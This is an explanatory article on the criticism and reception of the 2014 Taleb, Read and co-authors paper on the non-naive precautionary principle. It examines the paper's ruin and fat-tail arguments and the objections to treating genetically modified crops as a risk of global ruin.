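# Criticism and reception of the 2014 precautionary principle paper by Taleb, Read and co-authors

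## What did the 2014 paper argue, and who answered it?

The precautionary principle requires those who propose an action to prove it safe if it is suspected of risking severe harm to the public. Governments adopted a mild form in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Critics of stronger forms worry that officials could use them to block reasonable risks along with reckless ones.

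In 2014, Taleb, Read and colleagues tried to answer that worry by narrowing the rule in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Their non-naive precautionary principle applies only where the possible harm is both irreversible and systemic, meaning that it can spread through connected parts to the whole system. In those cases, nobody should take the action until its proponents have shown, to near-certainty, that it is safe. Taleb and his co-authors concluded that genetically modified organisms (GMOs) fall under the principle, and most of the dispute over the paper has been about that conclusion.

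Nassim Nicholas Taleb, the first author, is a statistician and former derivatives trader who taught risk engineering at New York University. He became famous with *The Black Swan* (2007), a book about rare events with extreme consequences. Rupert Read was a philosopher at the University of East Anglia, and Raphael Douady was a mathematician in Paris with the CNRS, the French national research organisation. Yaneer Bar-Yam, a physicist, and Joseph Norman worked at the New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI), which studies systems with many interacting parts. None of the five was a geneticist or agronomist. They argued that a risk analyst need not be a biologist, just as someone who analyses roulette need not be a carpenter, and they called the demand for such expertise the "carpenter fallacy".

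### Drafts and publication status

The critics read different versions of the paper. By spring 2014, a draft by Taleb, Bar-Yam and Read with genetic modification in its title was circulating online. The Genetic Literacy Project, an outlet that defends crop biotechnology, described that draft in *Black Swan author Nassim Taleb warns of unpredictable dangers from GMOs*. There must have been an earlier version, because the authors' later *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle* calls GMOs a "subplot" that the first version did not discuss.

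Douady and Norman had joined as co-authors by the summer. GMWatch, a site that campaigns against GMOs, reproduced the abstract of a five-author version dated 24 July 2014, with the subtitle "Fragility and Black Swans from Policy Actions". By 4 September the subtitle had become "with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms". The paper appeared under that title on arXiv, a public archive that does not require peer review, on 17 October 2014, the date given in NECSI's *Precautionary Principle*.

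No journal appears to have published the paper. The University of East Anglia's catalogue lists *The precautionary principle* (2014) as a 24-page New York University working paper, with no journal or DOI (the identifier publishers attach to articles). The French archive HAL, which received its record in February 2017, classes it as a preprint or working paper. In September 2026, Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues' project page, *The Precautionary Principle*, still carried the note "Under revision". Some readers held the lack of peer review against the paper. A writer for the environmental magazine Grist mentioned the lack of review in *Dealing with the rational fear about GMOs and global catastrophe*, but thought the argument worth examining anyway.

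### From local harm to ruin

Taleb, Read and their co-authors start by separating harm that stays local from harm that spreads. Kurt Cobb, a freelance writer who sympathised with them, gave an example of local harm in Resilience's *Ruin is forever* (2014): an explosion at a fireworks factory may ruin the people nearby, but it cannot set off a chain reaction around the world. Analysts can usually estimate such risks from past data, and a wrong estimate does limited harm. For these risks, the authors accept ordinary risk management, including cost-benefit analysis, which weighs an action's gains and harms, each multiplied by its probability. They grant that precaution is useful here too, but only as one consideration among several. For example, there was a precautionary case against cigarettes long before the evidence was conclusive.

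The precautionary principle becomes decisive when harm can spread to the whole system and end in ruin, a loss from which the system cannot recover. The term "ruin" comes from probability theory and insurance. A gambler who has lost his entire fortune cannot keep playing, and an extinct species does not come back. Mathematicians call such a state an absorbing barrier, meaning that a quantity that rises and falls over time stops changing once it gets there. A ruined gambler can still earn a new stake outside the game, but global ruin leaves nobody outside it to start again.

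Next comes repetition. Suppose an action carries a probability *p* of ruin each time somebody takes it. The chance of surviving one exposure is 1 − *p*, and the chance of surviving *n* independent exposures is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability of ruin somewhere along the way is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

In the paper's example, *p* is one in ten thousand, and the probability of ruin is about 1% after 100 exposures. It passes one half at around 6,900, reaches 63% at 10,000 (where the paper's graph ends) and 99% at about 46,000. A smaller *p* only delays ruin. At one in a million, reaching each of these probabilities takes about a hundred times as many exposures. The formula assumes that the exposures are independent, *p* stays the same, and people keep taking the risk.

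Taleb and his co-authors think people will keep taking tiny risks of ruin, because anyone who accepts one "one-off" risk as reasonable has no grounds for refusing the next. They conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". They exempt the kinds of risk that have long occurred in nature. The Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for some three billion years, so they put the chance that another such variation ends everything at practically zero. The main logical dispute about the paper is whether this exemption is wide enough, or whether the argument would still forbid nearly any new technology.

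A further argument applies even to a risk taken only once. The authors measure harm by adding up destruction over the time it lasts. Flood damage that a town repairs in five years has a finite total, but destruction that lasts for ever has an infinite one, and an infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. Gains are finite, however large, so they can never balance it. Even if the best estimate of the probability is exactly zero, uncertainty in that estimate leaves some chance of ruin, which makes the expected harm infinite again. The authors therefore claim that cost-benefit analysis is "no longer a useful paradigm" for ruin.

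Taleb, Read and their co-authors also argue that analysts cannot wait for evidence of ruin, because such evidence arrives too late to be of use. Analysts can instead examine how the parts of a system connect and decide from that whether harm could spread globally, without knowing what the harm would be. The authors describe this as relying "on probability theory without computing probabilities". This step matters a great deal because, in their argument, no evidence of benefit can outweigh a risk once it counts as systemic and possibly ruinous.

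### Fat tails and the burden of proof

Taleb, Read and their co-authors use fat tails to explain why modern risks should be systemic when nature's mostly were not. In a fat-tailed distribution, one extreme event can outweigh all the others together. Wealth has fat tails, since a single person can be richer than the poorest two billion combined, while human weight has thin tails, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. The paper's appendix defines this formally. Take *n* independent draws from a distribution, and let *S* be their sum and *M* the largest of them. The distribution has fat tails if the ratio P(*S* > *x*) / P(*M* > *x*) approaches 1 as *x* grows, which means that an enormous total is almost certainly due to one draw.

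When many small shocks are independent, they tend to even out, as the central limit theorem describes. Connected systems lose that protection because one failure can cause the next. The paper's example is the 2008 financial crash. Financial firms had grown more dependent on one another over the preceding decades, while anyone who relied on the historical record took reassurance from the calm data since the 1980s. In nature, oceans, mountains and deserts have kept most shocks local over millions of years, except for mass extinctions. Global trade and transport have weakened those barriers.

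The authors combine the two distinctions in a grid, and the precautionary principle occupies one cell of it.

| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, with calculated risks |
| Fat tails | Safe, with rigorous risk management | Precautionary principle applies |

Scale also matters, because harm grows faster than its cause. A fall from ten metres injures a person more than ten times as badly as a fall from one metre. A pollutant that does little damage in small amounts may do irreversible damage in large ones, so Taleb, Read and their co-authors would rather spread humanity's effects on the planet over many unrelated sources than concentrate them in a few. They also argue that people who distrust climate models should want more precaution about the climate, not less, because doubt about a scientific model widens the range of possible outcomes, including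 the worst.

For policy, the argument mainly puts the burden of proof on an action's proponents, who must show to near-certainty that it does no harm. Opponents don't have to show that it does. In *Response to review by Trevor Charles*, their reply to one biologist, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) wrote that "we do not need evidence of harm". Proponents who cannot meet that standard must drop the action or change it so that it can no longer cause ruin. Even when the threat of ruin is real, Taleb, Read and colleagues would rather remove its source or put up barriers to its spread than introduce a new intervention that might bring its own systemic risks.

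### Which technologies fall under the principle

Taleb, Read and their co-authors applied the precautionary principle to GMOs because modified plants can cross with wild ones and enter almost everyone's food, so a mistake could spread through ecosystems and diets before anyone noticed. They noted that almost 90% of American corn and 94% of soybeans were genetically modified by 2014.

This verdict rests on a contrast between bottom-up and top-down change. In the view of Taleb and colleagues, traditional breeders test small changes locally over generations, and a harmful variety dies out where it arose. Genetic engineers make a change from the top down, and farmers then plant the result over huge areas at once, often as a monoculture (a single crop covering a whole region). Biologists dispute this contrast more than anything else in the paper. Taleb and colleagues have also changed what they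 mean by "GMO". In their November 2014 reply, they meant any organism whose genes people had altered in a targeted way for an intended effect. On the project page, they say they mean transgenic organisms, which carry genes moved in by engineering.

The authors exclude small-scale nuclear power from the principle because even a serious accident does mostly local damage and specialists have studied the risks at length, but they would invoke the principle against nuclear power on a large enough scale. (Taleb disclosed in the paper that the American nuclear industry's main association had paid him for lecturing on risk in 2011.) The authors also exclude vaccination because they see no systemic risk in it, whatever other risk it may carry. They exclude antibiotics as long as their use stays local, since any harm then stays local too.

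### A dated guide to the respondents

Most of the answers appeared on blogs and in online magazines.

- 4 May 2014: a sceptic blogger who signs as "emilskeptic" replied to the three-author draft in Debunking Denialism's *Choking the Black Swan* (2014), mainly attacking the case against GMOs.
- 25 August 2014: Steven Novella, a neurologist who writes about science and pseudoscience, attacked both the principle and its use on GMOs in The NESS's *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014). He mentioned only two co-authors, but the passage he quoted is in the five-author text.
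- 31 August 2014: Cobb's summary for Resilience, from the July version, supported both the principle and its use on GMOs.
- 3 November 2014: the Genetic Literacy Project went after the five-author paper's case against GMOs, and Taleb's manners, in *Is Nassim Taleb a "dangerous imbecile" or on the pay of anti-GMO activists?*
- November 2014: David Ropeik, a specialist in risk, attacked the GMO case in the five-author version. The same outlet ran an excerpt as *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb's odd views on GMOs through a precautionary lens*.
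- Late November 2014: the biologist Trevor Charles reviewed the five-author text in a series of numbered comments, chiefly on GMOs. Taleb and colleagues answered him point by point on 28 November.
- 10 December 2014: the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk, writing two months after the arXiv version appeared, endorsed an objection by Stuart Hayashi to the treatment of GMOs. See Lusk (2014), in *GMOs and the Precautionary Principle*.
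- 7 October 2015: Giovanni Tagliabue, an Italian philosopher of the life sciences, attacked the use of the principle on GMOs in Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb's Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped "GMO" pseudo-category* (2015). He had the expanded five-author text and had also criticised the paper in *Nature Biotechnology*.
- 11 November 2015: the statistician Andrew Gelman (2015), to whom a reader had sent the five-author paper, wrote that he was "generally sympathetic" to Taleb's perspective.
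- 2 July 2019: a columnist for a South African news site attacked both the principle and the GMO case, five years after the five-author text came out, in Daily Maverick's *Why Nassim Taleb's anti-GMO position is nonsense* (2019).
- 16 November 2019: a blogger who draws on the physicist David Deutsch also attacked both, quoting the five-author text, in Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* (2019).
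- Undated: Parrott Lab, a plant research group at the University of Georgia, rejected the GMO case in the five-author working paper.
- Undated: Adam Merberg, a mathematician, attacked the mathematics behind the principle on his blog. The definition of fat tails that he disputed is in the appendix to the October version, and Taleb defended it in *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle*.

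## Would the ruin argument forbid any new technology?

Taleb and his co-authors limited their rule to global, irreversible ruin partly to avoid the usual complaint against precaution, that nothing is perfectly safe and so a rule against risk forbids everything. Some critics accepted the narrower rule. David Ropeik, in the piece excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, wrote that the rule "makes perfect sense" intellectually and objected only to its use on GMOs. Others thought it still forbade too much, because the infinite-harm argument applies at any probability above zero.

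### How small a risk counts

Steven Novella made this objection in The NESS with a hypothetical experiment. In it, physicists test a process that could provide cheap, clean fusion power but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a black hole and destroying the Earth. Novella would take that chance. He admitted that the case was contrived, and otherwise agreed that society should have essentially no tolerance for risks to civilisation, humanity or the planet.

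On a plain reading, Taleb and colleagues would refuse the experiment. They tell policymakers to treat "any genuine risk" of total ruin as inevitable, and an infinite harm multiplied by one in a trillion is still infinite. Sympathetic readers understood them the same way. One, writing on a University of British Columbia blog, took Taleb to mean that "even a tiny non-zero possibility" of ruin calls for the principle.

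Yet the authors also describe some risks as "practically of probability zero", and their evidence is nature's track record. Trillions of variations a day for three billion years come to at least 10^24 trials. If each had carried even a 1-in-10^23 chance of ending all life, the odds of life surviving until now would have been worse than one in 20,000. So the record does support a very low figure for variations of the kind nature has tried. (It is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody would be here to count the trials had one of them gone wrong.)

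But a very low probability is not zero, and the infinite-harm argument rules out any probability above zero, so it would forbid natural variations too. Elsewhere in the paper, the authors write that for thin-tailed risks, a rise in the probability of ruin from 10^−40 to 10^−30 is "not quite worrisome". This only makes sense if some probabilities are too small to matter. The authors never give a threshold, and one in a trillion, or 10^−12, is far above the figures they dismiss.

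Rupert Read gives the fullest reply in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, where he separates credible threats from "mad" ones, such as a Giant Pumpkin that takes revenge on the Earth. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument in *On Certainty* that a doubt needs grounds before anyone has to answer it. Read accepts that no algorithm can tell credible threats from mad ones and says that this takes judgement.

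That answers the pumpkin example, but it helps less with a threat that some informed people find credible and others do not, which is the kind of case a precautionary rule is needed for. Once someone judges a threat credible, the burden of proof falls on the technology's proponents and no benefit can outweigh the risk. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on that judgement, and Read offers no test for making it. A commenter on Gelman's post suggested shifting the burden only after a suspected risk has passed some minimum of evidence, but conceded that people would set the minimum in different places. A stated minimum would at least let them argue about the same thing. It would not settle Novella's case, where everyone knows the probability and the only question is whether to accept the risk. Read says that some harms are too serious to gamble with even when the odds are calculable,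 so he would presumably refuse.

### Ruin from doing nothing

Novella also complained that Taleb had left out the risks of the alternatives. He argued that feeding seven billion people takes land, fertiliser and pesticides, and that banning one technology makes farmers rely more on others, which may be riskier. Lusk endorsed Stuart Hayashi's similar objection that the argument resembles an experiment without a control group, because it assumes that using GMOs is riskier than not using them. Lusk added, in a passage the Genetic Literacy Project reposted, that similar logic could support adopting GMOs.

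The infinite-harm argument does not determine whether society should adopt a technology if ruin is possible either way. Let *a* be the probability of ruin if society adopts the technology, and *b* the probability if it does not. If ruin is infinitely harmful and both probabilities are above zero, the expected harm is infinite in both cases, so it cannot be used to rank the two choices. Someone who wants to avoid ruin has to compare *a* with *b* directly and choose the option with the smaller probability.

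Suppose the world already faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin, and a new technology would halve it while adding a one-in-a-million risk of its own. The total would fall from 0.1% to about 0.05%. A rule based only on the new risk would reject the technology and leave the world with nearly twice the chance of ruin. Similarly, if cheap fusion power lowered the chance of ruin from other causes by more than one in a trillion, someone who cared only about avoiding ruin would run Novella's experiment.

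The authors avoid this result by assuming that gains are always finite. A reader commenting under Gelman's post questioned that assumption, suggesting that the benefits of GMOs might also be infinite, or at least very large. The doubt is a good one because the authors trace the infinite harm of ruin to "the value placed on a future that ceases to exist", and if that value is infinite, saving the future must be an infinite benefit.

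Another commenter argued that the total welfare of everyone who will ever live is finite, so ruin only prevents further gains. On this view, cost-benefit analysis still works, with a very large number in place of infinity. For example, the experiment's expected toll among eight billion living people is 0.008 deaths. If ruin would also prevent a hundred trillion future lives, the expected loss is about 100 lives, which is serious but small enough to weigh against cheap power for the whole world. Novella questioned measuring harm by how long it lasts, asking whether any permanent harm, however slight, would count as infinite. Under the paper's formula it would, so trivial losses are excluded only by the paper's other condition, that the harm be systemic.

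Taleb and colleagues answer the point about alternatives mainly in their discussion of famine. They call it "deceitful" to cite hunger as a reason for GMOs, and compare it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They argue that an error in a new technology could do far more harm than the technology could do good, particularly where simpler remedies exist. This reply works when the existing problem is terrible but not ruinous. A famine can kill millions without ending humanity, so a technology that relieved it but added a real chance of extinction would fail the comparison of *a* with *b*. If the existing problem could itself end in ruin, the Russian roulette comparison fails, because someone who declines to play could die too.

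Read goes further than the 2014 paper here. He says the principle applies to inaction as well as action, and that people should ask what is precautious "on balance". He also rejects a forced choice between, say, GM crops and heavy pesticide use, and would look for a safer third course, such as agroecology. That is good advice where a third course exists, but that course will also carry some probability of ruin, and somebody still has to judge whether the probability is lower. Read thinks such judgements rest more on values and experience than on calculation, and he may be right. But even a rough comparison made that way may favour the new technology.

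Andrew Gelman himself objected to the form of the rule. He is wary of arguments from "the burden of proof" or "scientific near-certainty" because they remind him of the "one-sided bet", his name for the fallacy of counting only one side of a gamble. But he agreed with Taleb that society should treat correlated risks differently from individual ones. Car crashes kill people more or less independently, while an asteroid or a global war would kill them together.

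If a million people each run an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of death, about 1,000 will die, almost certainly between 900 and 1,100. If instead there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all million die together, the expected number of deaths is the same, but only the second risk can wipe out the group. Gelman thought GMOs deserved this separate treatment, though he said he had no real answer on what the policy should be. His point doesn't require extinction to be infinitely bad, only much worse than the same expected number of scattered deaths.

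### The comparison with Pascal's wager

Several readers compared the ruin argument to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that people should take steps to believe in God, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss from believing as long as God's existence has some positive probability. Gelman, replying to commenters who had made the comparison, called the wager a special case of the one-sided bet.

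William Briggs (2015), in *Attack Of The Black Swans From Outer Space*, turned the comparison into a parody, arguing that hostile aliens might detect our electronic signals and exterminate us, so we should switch off everything electrical at once. Briggs was attacking a later statement on climate change by Taleb and three others, and he relied partly on the false claim that the failure of climate models had disproved the threat of warming. But the parody doesn't depend on that claim, and it applies equally to the 2014 paper.

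Taleb and colleagues reject the comparison with Pascal's wager, and their project page lists a note entitled "Why the PP has nothing to do with Pascal's wager". Whether they are right depends on which of their arguments is being compared. In an online discussion, *Pascal’s Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*, one contributor reserved the name for cases where someone assigns a tiny probability to success and then uses a huge payoff to shut down further discussion. The infinite-harm argument fits this description whenever the probability of ruin is tiny, but the repetition argument does not, because it needs no infinity and is most worrying when the risk is appreciable, such as one in ten thousand.

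To the extent that the comparison holds, the ruin argument has the same problems as Pascal's wager. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson examine the separate difficulties that infinite utilities and extremely low probabilities create for the wager. The best-known objection is that rival gods could promise the same infinite reward for contrary beliefs. A society that could be ruined either by acting or by not acting faces the same problem. Comparing the probabilities of ruin also answers Briggs's objection about aliens, because suddenly switching off the world's electricity to avoid their notice would create a risk of collapse much greater than the risk it removed.

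### When repetition makes ruin certain

The repetition argument can stand without the infinite one, but it depends on how the risk changes over time. Taleb and colleagues write that anyone who keeps taking a tiny risk of ruin will eventually go bust "with probability 1". That is true if the risk stays the same each time. Now let it vary, and call it *p*₁ at the first exposure, *p*₂ at the second, and so on. If the exposures are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is

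(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

As long as no single exposure is certain to be fatal, this product shrinks to zero only if the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … grows without limit. Suppose the risk starts at one in ten thousand and halves each time. The sum is then

1/10,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2/10,000

The total probability of ruin cannot exceed the sum, so it stays below 0.02% however long the exposures continue. This holds only if the risk falls fast enough. If the risk is instead one in ten thousand divided by the number of the exposure (half as much the second time, a third as much the third), the sum has no limit and ruin is eventually certain. But the chance of ruin would reach 50% only after a number of exposures more than 3,000 digits long, which is too many to matter in practice.

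Even a constant risk takes time to accumulate. At a risk of one in a trillion per run, Novella's experiment would have to run once a day for about 1.9 billion years before the chance of disaster reached one half. That calculation assumes the runs are independent, and they may not be. If the one-in-a-trillion figure expresses doubt about whether the laws of physics allow the disaster, then the danger is present in every run or in none. In that case, a safe first run is evidence that the second will be safe, and the total risk stays near one in a trillion however many runs there are.

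A society could accept one small risk and still have grounds for refusing the next if it limited its total risk, contrary to what Taleb and his co-authors argue. With a limit of one in a thousand, it could accept ten separate risks of one in ten thousand and refuse the eleventh.

No society keeps such a budget, which is one reason to take the authors' worry seriously. Another is that each new technology may bring a different danger, and nothing guarantees that later dangers will be smaller. In *Taleb on GMOs*, Lusk reports on a podcast interview in which Taleb argued that each new genetic trait seems to add only a little risk while the dangers accumulate. The 2014 paper also says that the risk of extinction rises steeply as the world becomes more connected. If so, the sum of the risks could well grow without limit, but that is an empirical claim, which the ruin theorems cannot establish.

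The paper notes that mass extinctions have struck every few million years or more. If that natural risk never falls to zero, the same formula makes ruin certain even for a society that refuses every new technology, so eventual ruin does not distinguish a cautious society from a reckless one. It is more useful to ask how soon ruin is likely to come, and a technology that lowered the natural risk could postpone it.

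### The quarrel with Adam Merberg

The mathematician Adam Merberg got the angriest reply. In *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle*, Taleb accused him of bad faith and elementary mistakes, and mentioned that his co-authors had wanted to answer in more detail. Much of the dispute concerns the appendix's definition of fat tails. Taleb's defence of it is partly right, since the definition is standard.

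Taleb also said that the sum and the largest draw both grow over time, so the distribution of their ratio does not change. This is wrong for many fat-tailed distributions, including the one in his own reply, where the chance of a draw above *x* is (1 + *x*)^−α. If α is 3, the largest of 1,000 draws is typically about 10 and their sum about 500, so the largest makes up 2% of the total. For a million draws, the figures are about 110 and 500,000, or 0.02%. The largest draw keeps a substantial share only when the tail is so fat that the average is infinite, which here means α below 1. A footnote in Taleb's reply makes the claim correct by restricting it to very large totals.

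The slip barely weakens the ruin argument, but the example shows that fat tails alone don't establish how likely an enormous loss is or whether it would be irreversible. They imply that such a loss, if one occurs, will probably come from a single event.

### Progress and the growth of knowledge

Alan Forrester's post at Conjectures and Refutations makes a different objection, that precaution is itself dangerous. His argument comes from the physicist David Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which calls the precautionary principle "blind pessimism", a policy of avoiding everything not known to be safe. In Forrester's account, this policy assumes that present knowledge is basically sound and that innovation threatens it. But present knowledge, he argues, is full of errors, and any of them might be large enough to destroy civilisation. Nobody can limit their size in advance, because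 that would require knowing that every decision with higher stakes was correct. The only defence is to get better and faster at finding and correcting mistakes.

Forrester says that nothing in the paper addresses this, which isn't quite fair. Taleb and colleagues argue that progress has always come from bottom-up tinkering, in which mistakes stay small and people learn from them. They object only to trials whose failure could reach the entire system, since nobody would be left to learn from those. And if a mistake that looks small may turn out to be huge, that is a reason for care with new technologies as well as old ones. Forrester's objection still applies to speed, because a plague or an asteroid could arrive before slow, local trials finish, and a society that learns too slowly may be unprepared.

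*Reflections* dismisses the objection from progress as sophistry. It says that more than 99.9% of new technologies fail, so a rule against some of them need not hold progress back. But most failed technologies disappear without harming anyone, so the failure rate doesn't show how many could cause ruin. The objections that the paper lists as rational all concern whether a given case falls within the principle's domain. The list omits the objection that refusing a systemic, fat-tailed risk could be riskier than accepting it.

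The paper's replies to more familiar objections are better. The authors answer the complaint that the principle would stop people crossing the road by saying that pedestrians look before they cross, and that one person's death does not spread to others. They also consider the "butterfly effect", the idea that scratching one's nose might set off a chain of events that ends life on Earth. They reply that tiny disturbances in a system as large as the Earth grow only under special conditions, and that nature has survived trillions of them. Both replies succeed for acts that are local or that resemble what nature has already tried, but neither applies to a global technology with no natural precedent.

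The authors also rely mainly on nature's record to answer the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose 2003 working paper *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* criticised precaution in general. They quote his remark about a "false belief that nature is benign" and reply that nature need not be benign to have a good record of avoiding ruin. However, that record is for life as a whole. Most species that ever lived are extinct, and by the authors' definition each extinction was a ruin. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, a much shorter test than life's three billion. Forrester gives the example of the Black Death, which killed between 30% and 60% of Europe's population. Europe recovered, so it was not ruin, but it shows how much harm a threat that nobody engineered can cause. Read calls Sunstein's approach "highly problematic" but welcomes the room Sunstein leaves for an "anti-catastrophe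 principle", which Read considers close to his own.

So the principle would permit a great deal of technology, including anything whose failures stay local. But it would still restrict more than the authors' examples suggest. They exempt antibiotics provided that the scale of use stays local, yet doctors and farmers use antibiotics all over the world, and the paper's appendix lists treatment-resistant bacteria among their unintended effects. On a strict reading, the exemption therefore no longer applies.

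Read is more candid than his co-authors about the drawbacks of precaution. He writes that its "very radical implications" include "a serious slowing of technological 'progress'". Technologies that could spread like an epidemic would undergo very long testing in closed conditions, and others that might do harm at scale, such as new refrigerants, would start small and expand slowly. For example, he argues that if manufacturers had used bromine instead of chlorofluorocarbons as a coolant, the damage to the ozone layer would have come well before anyone had a chance to stop it.

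## Do genetically modified crops carry a risk of global ruin?

A reader can accept the precautionary rule and still deny that it applies to genetically modified crops. Trevor Charles, a bacterial geneticist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, made eleven comments on the paper's case against GMOs, most of them asking for a definition, a mechanism or a citation. Taleb and colleagues replied that many of the citations he wanted were irrelevant because they had derived the risk from probability theory, not from biological data, but they still answered all eleven comments, mostly with biological arguments.

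### Is "GMO" a single class of risk?

Charles asked which techniques the authors had in mind and whether these included mutation breeding, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep the useful mutants. The authors did not include it, because a breeder picks plants for their traits and changes the genes only indirectly.

Giovanni Tagliabue thinks the method used to produce a crop doesn't show whether it is safe, because different methods can produce the same trait. Writing for the Genetic Literacy Project, he compared the transgenic Amflora potato with the Super potato, a mutant that lacks the same type of starch. He also pointed out that conventional breeders have produced a toxic squash, a celery that gave people rashes and a poisonous potato called Lenape. He would assess each new variety individually, whatever method produced it.

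The authors cite a 2004 US National Academy of Sciences report, *Safety of Genetically Engineered Foods*, for their dividing line. The report ranked methods by how likely they were to cause unintended genetic effects.

| Rank (1 = least likely) | Method | Engineering? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selection within a uniform population | No |
| 2 | Selection within a mixed population | No |
| 3 | Crossing existing approved varieties | No |
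| 4 | Gene from a close relative, carried in by a bacterium | Yes |
| 5 | Crossing closely related species | No |
| 6 | Crossing distantly related species | No |
| 7 | Fusing cells from different plants | No |
| 8 | Variation that arises in tissue culture | No |
| 9 | Gene from a close relative, shot in on particles | Yes |
| 10 | Gene from a distant species, carried in by a bacterium | Yes |
| 11 | Gene from a distant species, shot in on particles | Yes |
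| 12 | Mutation breeding | No |

The ranking doesn't support the authors' conclusion that conventional breeding as a whole carries "much less uncertainty". Three of the four riskiest methods are forms of genetic engineering, as the authors say, but mutation breeding is the riskiest of all, and one engineering method ranks as safer than crossing two related species.

The authors replied that the order might differ for effects on whole organisms or ecosystems. They argued that mutation breeding mostly changes single letters of the genetic code, as happens in nature, and that a heavily mutated plant will usually be too sickly to do harm, whereas an engineered plant can stay healthy while carrying a hidden fault. That worry is reasonable, but radiation also deletes and rearranges stretches of DNA, and the Lenape potato, which was bred by ordinary crossing, was healthy and had a hidden fault.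 The authors concede that enough mutation would "warrant concern", yet they don't apply the principle to it.

Mutant crops are also widespread. Ronald Bailey (2016), science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, cited a UN database of more than 3,200 mutant varieties. Over 1,000 of them are staple crops, which farmers plant on tens of millions of hectares.

Emil Karlsson, who blogs at Debunking Denialism as emilskeptic, went further and argued that GM crops are safer than conventional ones. He said that breeding shuffles thousands of genes blindly while engineering changes a few known ones, and that GM crops then undergo more than ten years of testing. His source for the ten years was an industry survey that put the average time from discovery to launch at 13.1 years, but that period covers much more than safety testing.

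Precise genetic changes can also have unexpected effects. One of Gelman's readers made this point better than the authors did. Breeders have relied on the same kind of random genetic variation for centuries, so people have a fair idea of how often it goes wrong. Surprises in genetic engineering come from gaps in current knowledge, and in 2014 people had much less experience with them.

Replying to a later comment from Charles, the authors almost abandoned technique as the test. They said that either top-down or bottom-up change could move a gene between species, and that what matters is whether the result has gone through gradual selection and testing. On that view, an engineered plant that farmers adopted field by field over decades would be bottom-up, while a mutant that seed companies sold across a continent within a few seasons would be top-down. This is a sensible distinction between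 ways of introducing a crop, but it doesn't separate GMOs from other crops.

### From a crop to a catastrophe

Taleb, Read and their co-authors don't describe how a GM crop would ruin the planet, and argue that they don't need to. Wayne Parrott of the Parrott Lab proposed a scenario in which genes from a GM crop make other crops so desirable that the whole world plants them, then a new disease wipes them out and humanity starves. He rejected this scenario because no plant species grows everywhere, let alone a single variety, which has to suit the local temperature, day length and soil. Adapting a crop to a new region takes far more genes than anyone has seen move between plants. Most disease strains also need particular conditions, and farmers could hold off an epidemic with chemicals while breeders developed resistant varieties. Parrott added that if a plant could overcome all these obstacles,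 conventional breeders should be able to produce it too.

Something like this happened on a small scale in 1970, when a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop. Before genetic engineering existed, seed companies had bred a form of male sterility into most of the country's maize because it made hybrid seed cheaper to produce, but the trait also left the plants vulnerable to the fungus. The companies went back to normal seed within a couple of years.

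Charles complained that Taleb, Read and their co-authors had conflated monoculture with genetic engineering, although farmers can have either without the other. The authors answered that they had listed the two separately and were worried about the combination. Ivo Vegter, the Daily Maverick columnist, noted that their example, the Irish potato famine, came more than a century before genetic engineering. Bailey cited a 2010 survey of American seed catalogues that found more than 7,000 varieties of maize and 3,800 of soybean.

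Thousands of varieties can share one trait, as they did in 1970, and about nine-tenths of American maize and soybeans now carry traits from a small engineered set. Taleb, Read and their co-authors are right to worry about this uniformity. The remedy, which they also recommend, is more diversity, and it would apply equally to a conventionally bred trait.

Charles asked for a citation for the claim that GMOs spread uncontrollably, and the authors gave him *Transgene Escape*, a 2013 atlas of cases by Bauer-Panskus and colleagues. Few critics deny that genes escape. Bailey accepts that crops cross with wild relatives, and that this can produce hardier weeds or occasionally drive a rare plant extinct. He says conventional crops do the same, and that neither outcome is close to the end of life on Earth. Vegter adds that breeders have selected crops for traits that suit farms rather than the wild.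 An escaped gene for herbicide tolerance helps a wild plant only where somebody sprays that herbicide, while one for insect resistance could help it more widely.

Steven Novella, at The NESS, compared GMOs with invasive species, which he considers far more dangerous. He wrote that invasive species can devastate an ecosystem, but that the ecosystem settles into a new equilibrium. Using the authors' image of a fall, he argued that each GMO is like a one-foot fall, and that many such falls don't add up to a hundred-foot fall.

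The authors addressed the comparison in their reply to Charles. They argued that an invasive species does damage because it arrives somewhere that evolved without it, and that every ecosystem evolved without GMOs. This argument is too broad, because every ecosystem also evolved without last year's conventional maize. A maize plant with one added gene is still nearly all maize, and ecologists know a lot about how maize behaves.

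The remaining argument is a general one about connected systems. When Charles asked for a mechanism, the authors pointed to bank failures, blackouts and epidemics. But connection alone doesn't make harm spread widely. In a simple epidemic, an infection that passes to fewer than one new host on average dies out. A 2001 study by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, which the authors cite, found that even a weakly infectious agent can persist in networks where a few hubs have a very large number of connections. Whether harm from a crop would travel through such a network, and what the harm would be, are questions for ecologists, and the authors offer no estimate of either.

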